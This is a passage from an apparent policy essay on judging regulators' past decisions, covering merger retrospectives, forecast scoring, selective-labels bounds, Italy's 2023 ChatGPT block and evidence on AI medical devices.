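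Instagram then grew quickly, from 14 million UK users in March 2015 to 26 million in September 2018. Facebook's share of the time people in the UK spent on social networks fell from 86% to 58% between 2015 and 2018, yet its advertising revenue rose. Both services earned much more per hour of use than their rivals. This might mean that the merged company had the power to overcharge advertisers, or that the merger had made its advertising more effective. The merger removed a strong competitor if Instagram would have become popular on its own, but otherwise it may have helped Facebook compete with Twitter and Snapchat. The reviewers did not choose between these possibilities, so they did not say whether the clearance had done harm.

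The reviewers also could not forget that Instagram had become a giant. They admit that the gaps they found "can be properly perceived today" partly because economists now understand digital markets better. But a gap that officials could not have seen in 2012 should not count against them. I think the criticism about advertisers holds up best, because the OFT could have asked advertisers how they chose between platforms, whatever later became of Instagram. The claim that the OFT underestimated Instagram's potential is much more exposed to hindsight bias.

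The criticism of the OFT's November 2013 decision to clear Google's purchase of Waze, a navigation app, rests on facts available at the time. The OFT counted on competition from Apple Maps to constrain Google, but Apple Maps ran only on Apple's phones, which made up about 30% of UK smartphone sales, so Android users could not switch to it. The reviewers also thought that the OFT may have had enough evidence to see Waze as a serious future competitor. But they did not judge the outcome, because they could not tell whether Waze would otherwise have grown independently, found another buyer or failed.

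A doubtful prediction about a travel merger seems to have done little damage. Priceline, which owned Booking.com, bought the price comparison site Kayak in 2013. The OFT reasoned that Kayak would not favour Priceline's offers in its search results, because users would quickly notice and leave. Argentesi and colleagues found that Kayak's results did favour Booking.com, but Kayak was probably too small for this to shut out competitors. Argentesi and colleagues could judge Expedia's purchase of a similar site, Trivago, only by its outcome, because the deal fell outside the UK's merger rules and officials had never assessed it.

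The reviewers found the OFT's reasoning on Amazon's 2011 purchase of the online bookshop The Book Depository mostly convincing. The OFT knew that The Book Depository also sold through Amazon's Marketplace, and it looked at competition between sellers there. But it did not consider that Amazon, which controlled access to Marketplace customers, might favour The Book Depository over other sellers after the merger. To check prices, the reviewers compared 7,014 titles with a small set of bestsellers, on which they expected the merger to have less effect. Nine weeks after the clearance, prices had risen by 1.52% for the large sample and 3.13% for the bestsellers, so the comparison showed no sign of harm. But nine weeks is very short, and the two shops competed on bestsellers too. Amazon closed The Book Depository in 2023, so a reviewer today would have to consider whether it would have survived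 alone.

Argentesi and colleagues concluded that the gaps did not undermine the legitimacy of the decisions. They called the Instagram and Waze clearances possible "missed opportunities" for challengers to emerge, and found the other two less controversial. They also argued that wrongful clearances do more harm in digital markets, where a young company may be the only real threat to a dominant one, and that authorities should therefore act on less certain evidence. In the threshold rule, this means a higher *H*. An official who used a lower *H* in 2012 could have read the evidence on Instagram correctly and still have made a decision that would count against them under Lear's approach.

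The CMA later commissioned a similar review of four 2017 mergers between companies at different stages of a supply chain. Aigner, Balaguer Lopez and colleagues (2022), in *Ex-post Evaluation of Vertical Mergers*, agreed with two of the clearances and left the other two open, since only long-term developments would show whether they were justified. Their most useful finding was that, when Mastercard bought the payments company Vocalink, the CMA inconsistently analysed what the reviewers considered a single concern about cash payments. It found a problem when it treated the companies as competitors, but none when it treated one as the other's supplier. A reviewer can spot an inconsistency like this without knowing what happened after the merger, so hindsight is much less of a problem.

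### What the US ruling on Instagram adds

The FTC also investigated the Instagram purchase in 2012 and closed its inquiry that August without acting. In 2020 it sued Facebook, now called Meta, for illegally maintaining a monopoly, partly by buying Instagram. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the case in November 2025 after a trial. He ruled that the FTC had not shown that Meta was a monopoly at that time, and he counted TikTok and YouTube among its competitors.

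The FTC appealed, and MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported in October that the agency was still urging the appeals court to reinstate the case. Meta had told the court in August that friends' posts now make up less than 15% of posts in Facebook's feed and 5% in Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce also opposed the appeal, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*.

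Boasberg's finding about the market in 2025 is weak evidence about the clearances in 2012. The merger could have harmed users and advertisers for several years and then mattered less once TikTok became popular. The FTC also had to prove its case, so its failure does not establish that the merger was harmless. An FTC win on appeal would not show that officials were careless in 2012, either.

The ruling does count against the fear that buying Instagram would protect Facebook from competition indefinitely. But it only modestly supports the OFT's reasoning, because the OFT relied on existing competitors, and TikTok did not yet exist. The same caution applies to AI systems that change after release. A chatbot's safety after two years of updates does not show that it was safe when a regulator cleared it.

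### Checking an authority's own predictions

A reviewer can also check whether the authority's predictions came true, without judging whether the decision was right. Officials often clear a merger because they expect something specific, such as a new competitor entering the market. A few years later, a reviewer can usually find out whether one did. Lear's *Ex-post review of merger control decisions* (2006), a study for the European Commission, proposes a method that includes this kind of check. It also discusses whether an authority should be faulted for missing an event nobody could have foreseen.

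New Zealand's Commerce Commission has used this approach since 2015, partly because it rarely has enough data for a good price comparison. Its *Commission reviews past merger decisions to assess competitive impacts* (2024) describes a review of 13 applications that checked whether expectations, such as the arrival of new competitors, had come true. One lesson was that companies in a market commonly overstate how likely this is.

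The New Zealand Commerce Commission's *Ex-post merger review report 2025/2026* (2026) covers three mergers cleared in 2021 and 2022 on the condition that the companies give up parts of their business or distribution rights. It concludes, based largely on voluntary interviews, that these remedies worked. It also explains why a failed prediction is not necessarily a mistake. Under New Zealand law, the test is whether there is a "real chance" that a merger will substantially reduce competition, and a real chance can be less than 50%, so officials can be right to worry about harm that never happens.

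Australia's competition authority, the ACCC, reviewed six mergers that it had not opposed. According to ACCC (2022), companies had made many claims about possible new competitors, but almost none of those competitors had appeared. The ACCC had expected new competitors to protect medium-sized customers after a merger of cold-storage companies. This did not seem to happen, and those customers apparently faced much larger price rises than big customers did. ACCC's *Review of past merger decisions reveals mixed outcomes*, which covers a later set of cases, again warns about relying on new entry.

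One failed prediction may be bad luck, but when the same kind of prediction keeps failing in the same direction, the method is probably at fault. Repeated failures also make the next one harder to excuse. An Australian official who accepted a vague promise of new competition in 2015 might have been reasonable, but an official who accepts one now would have to justify doing so despite the ACCC's own findings.

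The Australian review also found cases where companies had misled the ACCC. One buyer's internal documents had forecast extra revenue from higher prices after the merger. Later versions, written when the company expected to deal with the ACCC, left out this forecast, which seems to have been accurate. If officials had no reasonable way of finding the earlier version, the bad outcome was not their fault.

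KPMG's *Entry and expansion in UK merger cases* (2017), written for the CMA, covers eight clearances in which new or growing competitors were an important reason for the decision. In three, the predicted competition arrived. In another, the company that officials expected to enter never did, but an existing supplier expanded and seems to have had the same effect. The evidence on a fifth case was limited. The remaining three had all gone through a longer, second-stage investigation, and competitors did not enter as predicted in any of them. All three showed some signs of price rises.

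The more confident the officials were, the more damning it is that all three predictions failed. If each prediction independently had a 50% chance of coming true, all three would fail one time in eight. At 80%, all three would fail less than one time in a hundred. UK officials had to consider whether entry was "likely", which could mean either 50% or 80%.

These reviews also mostly cover mergers that were allowed, so they can identify expected competitors that never arrived, but not competitors whose arrival would have made a blocked merger harmless. IEU Monitoring's *The EU Commission publishes a call for tender* describes a somewhat broader European Commission study, with a sample of 15 to 25 decisions from 2012 to 2018 in which arguments about entry, expansion or imports were important. One was the merger of two Greek airlines, which the Commission allowed because one of them was failing.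 The Commission had predicted that rivals were unlikely to enter 11 routes, and in 2023 it asked companies whether that had proved correct, according to LexBlog.

Even a broad sample tests only the predictions that officials made, so a reviewer also has to look for what they left out. For example, a list of the OFT's predictions about Instagram would not show that it failed to study advertisers' choices.

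### Scoring written probabilities

Competition authorities already have many numerical predictions to check. Andrews and Ormosi (2025), in *Merger simulations in EU merger control*, collected nearly 1,000 price predictions from simulations cited in European Commission decisions. An AI regulator could go further and write down a probability whenever it closes an inquiry or clears a system. Reviewers could then score those probabilities with a formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. For events that either happen or do not, the usual version is:

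Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a regulator closes five inquiries and makes a forecast about the next 12 months in each case.

| Event | Forecast | Happened? | (*f* − *o*)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A car crashes in the way the regulator investigated | 10% | No | 0.01 |
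| A chatbot company misses the deadline for its safety audit | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| A hospital reports that a scan-reading tool missed a stroke | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Researchers get around a model's new safeguards | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| A company reverses a change it promised to make | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.64, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.128. A forecaster who said 40% every time, which is how often the events happened, would have scored 0.24. The regulator did better, but five forecasts are far too few to show skill. If the hospital had reported no missed stroke, the regulator's score would have been 0.048.

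Officials should expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. If an official believes an event has probability *q* but writes down *f*, the score they should expect is (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Their choice of *f* doesn't affect the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *q*. An official who shades a forecast to make a clearance look safer should therefore expect a worse score.

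The Brier score barely separates good forecasts of rare disasters from bad ones. Suppose one in every hundred cleared systems causes serious harm. A regulator that gives every system a 1% chance of doing so will score 0.0099, and one that gives every system a 0% chance will score 0.0100, even though the second is badly wrong about the risk. Forecasts of more common events, such as minor incidents or failed fixes, would give reviewers more evidence. The regulator would also have to define each event in advance and make sure that someone looks for it, since a regulator that never looks for incidents can make its optimistic forecasts appear correct.

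A regulator with a good score may still have made bad decisions if it weighed the possible losses badly. Writing down the probability makes that easier to check too. If a regulator puts the risk of serious harm at 2%, accepts that a system should be stopped at 1%, and clears the system anyway, its decision was wrong by its own reasoning, even if nobody gets hurt.

### Reviewers who do not know the outcome

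The most direct protection against hindsight is to give reviewers the file as it stood on the day of the decision and not tell them what happened next. Even experts need this protection. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in real cases. Some received a version in which the patient's injury was temporary, and others an otherwise identical version in which it was permanent. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

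New Zealand's reviewers are staff who did not work on the original case. This makes them less likely to defend the original decision, but they still know how the market developed. To hide the outcome, an authority would need to remove later documents from the file and mix cases that went badly with cases that went well, because reviewers who received only the bad ones would soon guess. It could also tell half the reviewers the outcome and compare the two groups' verdicts to see how much hindsight affected them.

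Reviewers who do not know the outcome can also help decide what officials should have investigated. In the Waymo case, a panel could read the file from July 2025 and list the questions it would have asked before closing the inquiry. If most of the panel asked how the cars behaved around school buses, that would be good evidence that the agency should have asked too. If nobody did, it would be harder to call the omission unreasonable.

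This method would not work with people who had already heard about the school bus incident, and almost every competent reviewer knows what became of Instagram. It suits obscure cases better, which make up most of a regulator's work. It also depends on a detailed file. Reviewers who receive only a short closing notice will know what the authority decided but have little evidence for judging whether it should have decided differently.

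## How can one estimate what would have happened under the opposite decision?

Even complete records can't show how a stopped system would have behaved. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 AI systems. It clears 80, of which 4 cause serious harm, and stops the other 20. If it had cleared all 100, between 4 and 24 would have caused serious harm, depending on how many of the 20 stopped systems would have done so.

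The regulator presumably stopped those 20 systems because they looked worse than the rest, so the 5% harm rate among the cleared systems may not apply to them. If it did, they would have added one harmful system, for a total of 5. Bail decisions are the standard example of this selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have missed the court date or committed another crime.

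A reviewer could compare each stopped system with cleared systems that had similar records. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision and the risk. It could fail if, for example, the regulator stopped a chatbot because the company's engineers gave evasive answers in a meeting and nobody wrote that down. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) covers cases like this, in which the decision-maker knew things that are missing from the data. The data then generally support only a range, like the 4% to 24% above.

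### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

New York City assigns defendants to judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more defendants than others. Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors used this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, because their later behaviour was known. An algorithm then chose the riskiest of them to jail, until the share released matched that of stricter judges. The researchers could then compare the outcome with the stricter judges' results. This method can estimate what would have happened if a judge had released fewer defendants, but not more, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

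Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same random assignment to narrow the range for the missing outcomes. Suppose, for example, that the AI regulator assigns cases at random to two reviewers.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems reviewed | 100 | 100 |
| Cleared | 80 | 95 |
| Cleared and harmful | 4 | 7 |
| Stopped | 20 | 5 |
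| Possible harm rate if all were cleared | 4% to 24% | 7% to 12% |

Because of the random assignment, the two groups of systems should be equally dangerous, apart from chance. The true harm rate must therefore fall within both ranges, so it is between 7% and 12%. In general, if *r* is the share of a reviewer's systems that were cleared and caused harm, and *s* is the share stopped, then:

largest *r* ≤ harm rate if all were cleared ≤ smallest (*r* + *s*)

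Between 3 and 8 of the 20 systems the strict reviewer stopped would have caused serious harm. At least 12 were harmless, so stopping them was a wrongful intervention by the outcome standard. The strict policy could still be better. If a wrongful clearance is 99 times as bad as a wrongful intervention, stopping even 3 harmful systems easily justifies stopping 17 harmless ones.

Rambachan's bounds hold even if the lenient reviewer would stop some systems that the strict one would clear. To get a single number, a researcher could extrapolate. The harm rate rose from 4% to 7% as the share cleared rose from 80% to 95%, so a straight line would reach 8% at 100%. But the five systems that even the lenient reviewer stopped may well have been the worst. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) used the assignment of judges in New York to estimate average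 risk for each racial group. Rambachan warns that the result of extrapolating can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the line if no judge releases nearly everyone.

Other researchers fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that a case would have turned out badly if several decision-makers consistently reject cases like it, as *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes. That would be circular in a retrospective, because it assumes that reviewers who agree never stop a harmless system.

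Rambachan mainly wanted to find out whether judges predict badly. A judge who jails many people may simply care more about missed court dates, which in the threshold rule means a higher *H*, the loss from a wrongful clearance. He therefore tested whether judges ranked risks in the wrong order. Suppose a regulator reviews scan-reading tools for a single disease, so a missed case is equally bad whoever made the tool. Of the cleared tools from established companies, 10% turn out to be harmful, while by the bounds at most 6% of the stopped tools from new companies would have been. No value of *H* can justify this pattern. The regulator should have stopped some of the first group and cleared some of the second.

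By this test, at least 20% of New York judges made systematic mistakes between 2008 and 2013. They paid too little attention to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The finding depends on an assumption about which facts may legitimately change how much a judge dislikes each kind of error. An AI regulator would have to make a similar assumption. For example, if the regulator worries more about harm to children, a reviewer should compare children's products only with one another.

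The method also needs many cases. In the example, the gap between 4 and 7 harmful systems is smaller than its standard error. Each reviewer would need about 460 cases before a gap of three percentage points was twice its standard error. The regulator would have to record who decided each case and look equally hard for harm in both groups. The reviewers would also have to differ only in which companies they clear. If the lenient one watches cleared companies more closely, the harm rates will differ for that reason too.

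An office that handles thousands of complaints about AI products could probably meet these conditions if it assigned the complaints to officials at random. Reviews of frontier models could not, because there are few such models and the same officials may handle all of them.

### Italy's block of ChatGPT

When there are too few cases within one country, researchers can compare countries that decided differently, usually with a difference-in-differences study. The parallel-trends assumption in such a study is doubtful if a government acts because something is already going wrong. If a country blocks a chatbot after a sudden wave of incidents, the wave might have passed anyway, and researchers would wrongly attribute the decline to the block. *Capacity Building Workshop on the Ex-Post Evaluation of Competition Authorities' Enforcement Decisions* (Duso and Ormosi, 2015) advises researchers to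 find out what triggered an event before they treat it as a natural experiment.

Italy's block of ChatGPT was a good natural experiment because the reason for it was unrelated to how Italian programmers were doing at the time, and they had almost no warning. The country's data protection authority, the Garante, blocked the chatbot on 1 April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train it. The Garante lifted the block in late April after OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded to its concerns.

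Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) made a first estimate of the block's effects within three weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. They studied over 8,000 people in Italy, Austria and France who used GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their preferred measure was whether a user published a release, which is a downloadable version of a program. They compared the Monday and Tuesday after the block with the same days a week earlier. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to Austria and France. The average was 2.4%, so this was a fall of about 50%.

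The evidence for this figure was weak. The standard error was 0.5 percentage points, so the true fall could plausibly have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Kreitmeir and Raschky also tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and only this one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the block had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one significant result. The effect had also disappeared by the Wednesday.

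Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), replaced their first and reached a very different conclusion. It covered more than 36,000 users over four working days on each side of the block, and added Spain to the comparison group. They now measured whether a user did any productive work on GitHub that day, such as submitting or reviewing code, and found no clear effect overall. Closures of issues, which are bug reports or requests for changes, did fall by nearly a third, but from a very low level.

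Less experienced users seemed to do better without ChatGPT. For the first two working days, they were about 10% more likely to do productive work, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have given beginners code whose faults they couldn't recognise, or it may have distracted them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. "Less experienced" here means only that someone had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later.

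Unlike the second study, a third, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that the productivity of Italian users fell by 8.7% immediately after the block.

| Study | Who and what | Estimated effect of the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Users with an organisation; releases over two working days | About −50% |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | All users; any productive work over four working days | Unclear, between about −4% and +9% |
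| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Users with newer accounts; any productive work over two working days | About +10% |
| *Beyond Code* | Italian users; productivity immediately after the block | −8.7% |

Even the direction of the effect depends on which programmers, outcome and days a researcher chooses. Of Kreitmeir and Raschky's two papers, the second is clearly more reliable. In it, they repeated the calculation for two weeks without a block, the week before it began and the week before Easter 2022, and found no effect. Leaving out any one comparison country didn't change the results much, and the improvement in beginners' accepted changes remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes.

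Both papers probably still understate the uncertainty. They treat each programmer as a separate piece of evidence, but the block happened once, in one country. If something else kept Italian programmers busy that week, it would have affected thousands of them together, and the standard errors would not reflect that.

### How Italians got round the block

People in Italy could still reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky built a synthetic control for Italy from other EU countries. On a scale of 0 to 100, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points above the synthetic control on the first working day of the block and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Because searches indicate only interest, the economists also looked at Tor, a free network that hides a user's location. Use of its standard entry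 points barely changed, but use of its unlisted ones, which are harder to detect and block, rose by about 9%.

These workarounds make the measured effect smaller than the effect on people who really lost access. If the block doesn't affect those who get round it:

average effect = share who lost access × effect on those who lost access

For example, if a quarter of the programmers in *Beyond Code* had kept using ChatGPT, an average fall of 8.7% would mean a fall of 11.6% among the others. Including programmers who had never used ChatGPT also makes the estimated effect smaller. Kreitmeir and Raschky likewise describe their results as a lower bound. But in their first paper, they thought output probably fell because getting round the block took time. If so, some of the loss fell on people who kept their access, and the formula would exaggerate the effect on the rest.

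Programmers could also still use other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. Kreitmeir and Raschky list Claude and Bard as alternatives too, although Google had opened Bard only in the United States and Britain by then. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing ChatGPT for a few days while some substitutes were available, not of losing all AI tools. Programmers now rely on AI much more but also have many more models to choose from, so a block today could do either more or less damage.

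These studies measure part of *C*, the loss from stopping a system, and only for programmers who use GitHub. They don't estimate how much harm the block prevented. A full estimate would have to cover students, translators and everyone else who used ChatGPT, and measure how much privacy Italians gained.

That gain is hard to measure. Blocking Italian users didn't remove the personal data already in the model, though it did limit how much new information Italians typed into ChatGPT during April. The block's main benefit may have been pressure on OpenAI to change its practices. But if OpenAI made the same changes for all of Europe, people in France and Austria benefited too, and a comparison with those countries would show no benefit. A reviewer who relied only on the productivity studies would have a measure of the block's harm but not of its benefit, and could easily treat the benefit as zero.

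### When users switch to something else

Stopping a system prevents less harm if its users move to another one that is just as dangerous. Suppose a regulator blocks a chatbot with *N* users. Let *h*₁ be the harm per user on the blocked chatbot, *h*₂ the harm per user on the alternative, and *s* the share of users who switch. Then:

harm prevented = *N* × (*h*₁ − *s* × *h*₂)

If the blocked chatbot has a million users and causes 100 serious incidents a month, *h*₁ is 1 in 10,000 per user per month. If 60% of the users move to a rival with the same risk, the block prevents only 40 of the 100 incidents each month. If the rival is twice as dangerous, the block causes 20 additional incidents a month.

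A study could badly overstate the block's effect by using the rival as the comparison group. Suppose the rival also had 100 incidents a month before the block. Incidents on the blocked chatbot then fall by 100, while incidents on the equally risky rival rise by 60 because of its new users. Subtracting one change from the other gives a reduction of 160, when the true reduction is 40. Duso and Ormosi warn that using rivals for comparison in merger studies usually makes the estimate too small, but here it makes the estimate too large. Counting incidents across all chatbots in the country would avoid the mistake.

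Users of a suspended AI system can also go back to people. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company took its cars off the road everywhere. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) cites a September 2023 report that Cruise cars had 94% fewer at-fault accidents than human-driven ride-hail cars. If that figure is right and most passengers went back to human drivers, the suspension probably led to more accidents.

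Lehner and Yeo treat this as a case where one unusual accident outweighed good statistics. But California's motor vehicle department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A regulator that no longer trusts a company's data has reason to doubt its accident record too, so the suspension is easier to defend than it looks from the 94% figure.

### Global releases and early reactions

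When a company releases a model everywhere on the same day, no country is left unaffected to serve as a comparison. Economists who study local mergers can use comparison markets far enough away that the merger doesn't affect them. This doesn't work for a chatbot, because people can reach it as easily from Vienna as from Rome.

Researchers can still compare people who are more exposed to the model with people who are less exposed, such as speakers of languages that the model handles well and speakers of languages that it handles badly. But this comparison measures only the difference in the model's effect between the two groups. If a new model leads to 5 more successful scams per 1,000 people in the first group and 3 more in the second, the estimated effect will be 2, which leaves out the 3 additional scams per 1,000 that both groups suffered.

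Companies may also react before the decision. Suppose a product causes 100 incidents a month when a regulator opens an inquiry. The company fixes some faults in response, and incidents fall to 60 a month by the time the regulator orders a recall. After the recall they fall to 50. A study that starts with the recall will estimate that the regulator prevented 10 incidents a month, while one that starts with the inquiry will estimate 50. The larger figure is more relevant for deciding whether the inquiry was worth opening, although the company might have made some of the fixes anyway. A reviewer should start the comparison when the company first learned of the regulator's interest and check how much the answer changes with other dates.

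Competitors may react too, as the ICO hoped they would to its Snap investigation. If they improved their own chatbots in response, a study that used them as the comparison group would miss this benefit, and the more they improved, the less effective the investigation would look.

### Thresholds, restarts and matched products

Some rules apply only above a fixed threshold, such as a set amount of computing power used to train a model. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A researcher could compare models just above the threshold with models just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any sudden difference in harm at the threshold is the effect of the rule.

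Developers can choose how much computing power to use, so a company that wants to avoid the rule can stop slightly below the threshold. Companies that do this may also be less careful in other ways. An unusual number of models just under the threshold would be a warning sign of such avoidance. There may also be only a few models close to the threshold on either side. Even a good estimate would apply only to those models, and regulators usually worry most about models far above the threshold.

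Sudden stops and restarts give a researcher two chances to see an effect, as Tosco's purchase and later sale of refineries did. If a product is dangerous, incidents should fall when it leaves the market and rise when it returns. This assumes that the same product comes back, but regulators usually allow a restart because something has changed, as when OpenAI addressed the Garante's concerns. If incidents stay low after the restart, the product may never have been dangerous, or the fix may have worked. Someone would have to test the old version to find out which.

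An evaluator can also compare two similar products that were treated differently, as when a regulator investigates one company's chatbot but not its competitor's. The comparison is fair if the regulator's choice had nothing to do with risk. For example, it might have had staff for only one inquiry and picked the company that came first alphabetically. Normally, though, a regulator picks the product that worries it more. Duso and Ormosi recommend formal matching methods over picking a comparison by hand, but no method can match products on a concern that the regulator never recorded.

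Researchers can often run an AI product that was stopped, an option that merger studies don't have. Lehner and Yeo suggest having doctors read the same set of scans with and without an AI tool, using different doctors for each. A regulator that refused to clear such a tool could do this with old scans from patients whose later diagnoses are known. This would come close to showing what harm the refusal prevented or what benefit it blocked. The method would work less well for a companion chatbot, whose harms may depend on months of conversation with a lonely user.

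### Decisions with more than two options

A regulator that imposed conditions had at least two alternatives: clearing the system without conditions and stopping it. A reviewer has to say which alternative the estimate refers to. Rambachan's main method assumes that there are only two choices and that the decision has no effect of its own on the outcome. Conditions break both assumptions because they add a third choice and are meant to change what happens. He extends his framework to such cases in an appendix.

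Clearing systems with conditions also widens the range of possible answers. Suppose a regulator clears 60 systems outright, clears 30 with conditions, and stops 10. Three of the systems cleared outright cause serious harm, and so do 3 of those cleared with conditions. Assume the conditions never made a safe system harmful. If the regulator had cleared all 100 without conditions, between 3 and 30 of the systems that had conditions would have caused serious harm, and so would between 0 and 10 of the stopped systems. Adding the 3 harmful systems that were cleared outright gives a total between 6 and 43.

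The conditions may have reduced harm even if 10% of the systems with conditions caused harm, compared with 5% of the others. The regulator probably imposed conditions on the riskier systems, and without the conditions, 30% of those systems might have caused harm. If the regulator assigned cases to reviewers at random, comparing harm rates between reviewers who often impose conditions and reviewers who rarely do would help estimate the effect of the conditions.

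### When there is only one case

A single unusual decision, such as the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in mid-2026, may have no useful comparison group. A reviewer then has to ask experts what would have happened. Lehner and Yeo advise against asking experts how often people would have made a mistake without AI. They expect experts to overestimate their own accuracy and, after an AI error, to believe that they would never have made it themselves.

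Experts also learn about a biased set of cases. Lehner and Yeo illustrate this with invented numbers for an AI tool that helps doctors find cancer. Per 1,000 patients, doctors using the tool find 25 cancers they would otherwise have missed and miss 10 they would otherwise have found, so the tool helps overall. But a missed cancer usually leads to an investigation, while a correct diagnosis rarely does. If reviewers discover 80% of the misses the tool caused and 1% of the cancers it helped find, they will learn of 8 misses and, on average, 0.25 successes. An expert who relied on these known cases would think the tool did far more harm than good.

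When no data exist, asking experts in a structured way is better than asking one official for an overall impression. The reviewer can divide the question into parts, give all the experts the same evidence, and collect their written answers before they talk to one another. The reviewer can also include similar questions with known answers to help identify which experts are overconfident.

For a suspended model, experts might estimate the chance that someone would have used it in a serious cyberattack during the suspension, and the chance that the attacker could not have done the same with a different model. If their answers range from 0.5% to 10% for the first and from 10% to 60% for the second, multiplying the two gives a chance of between 0.05% and 6% that the suspension prevented an attack.

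The highest figure is 120 times the lowest, and an average would hide that. Whether the disagreement matters depends on the threshold for intervening. If the threshold is a 1% chance of an attack, some of these experts should support the suspension and others should oppose it. If an attack would be 9,999 times as bad as an unnecessary suspension, the threshold is 0.01%, and even the most sceptical expert should support the suspension.

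## Which outcomes show whether an AI clearance was right?

Competition authorities can usually start with prices when they check whether a clearance was right, but AI oversight has no comparable measure. There is no agreed way to add up harms such as missed strokes, leaked photographs and cyberattacks, and prices don't reflect many of the benefits, such as a diagnosis made an hour sooner.

### What a reviewer could count

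| Outcome | Why it is useful | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries and financial losses | Closest to what people care about | Harm that nobody traces to the system, and harm that the system prevented |
| Recalls | Public, with a date and a named product | Faults that nobody reports or that a company fixes quietly |
| Complaints | Arrive early and can cover harms such as distress | People who don't know that AI was involved |
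| Near misses | Should be more common than injuries | Errors that nobody catches |
| Safeguards that someone later breaks | Test a specific prediction by the authority | Whether anyone used the weakness to do harm |
| Capabilities that people discover after release | Show what the earlier tests overlooked | Whether other available systems could already do the same |
| Benefits lost through delay | Show the cost of stopping or waiting | The people who lost out, since they never used the system |

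Only the last row covers the losses from stopping a system, so a reviewer who omits it will find wrongful clearances but no wrongful interventions.

Delaying a useful tool can do about as much harm as clearing a faulty one. Suppose a new stroke-detection tool has a 90% chance of working and saving 20 people a month from serious disability, and a 10% chance of having a fault that disables 50 extra people a month until doctors notice it two years later. A six-month trial would reveal the fault. Waiting for the trial allows an expected 108 disabilities that the tool would have prevented (90% of 20 × 6) and avoids an expected 120 that the fault would have caused (10% of 50 × 24), so the trial is slightly better than immediate clearance. If doctors would notice the fault after 18 months, the trial avoids only 90, and the regulator should clear the tool at once.

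The table omits test accuracy because accuracy describes the system rather than what happens to the people who rely on it. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 cases in which good test results did not carry over to real use. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to flag patients who may have sepsis. It did well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients.

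### Dividing by use

In 2021 the device maker Acclarent added machine learning to TruDi, a system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA had received eight unconfirmed reports of problems with the system, one of which involved an injury. Over the next four years the FDA received at least 100 such reports, and at least 10 patients were injured, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Two patients who had strokes are suing. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

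Reports therefore rose from fewer than 3 a year to about 25, roughly a ninefold increase. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation did not change. Reuters doesn't give the number of operations, so readers can't calculate that rate from its figures. News of the lawsuits may also have prompted more reports, and the FDA sometimes receives several about one incident. The increase is still a good reason to ask the company for the number of operations, especially since most of the alleged injuries involved the same kind of error, with the system giving surgeons the wrong location.

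The FDA warns against using these reports to calculate rates, follow trends or compare devices, because many events go unreported and the agency does not know how often people use each device (*About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*). Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a home glucose meter, account for 63% of them. (The paper also attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own breakdown the four largest product types add up to only 82%.) These two products may be unusually faulty or unusually popular, or their makers may be more diligent about reporting. The database lists two deaths, neither of which was attributed to the device in the report.

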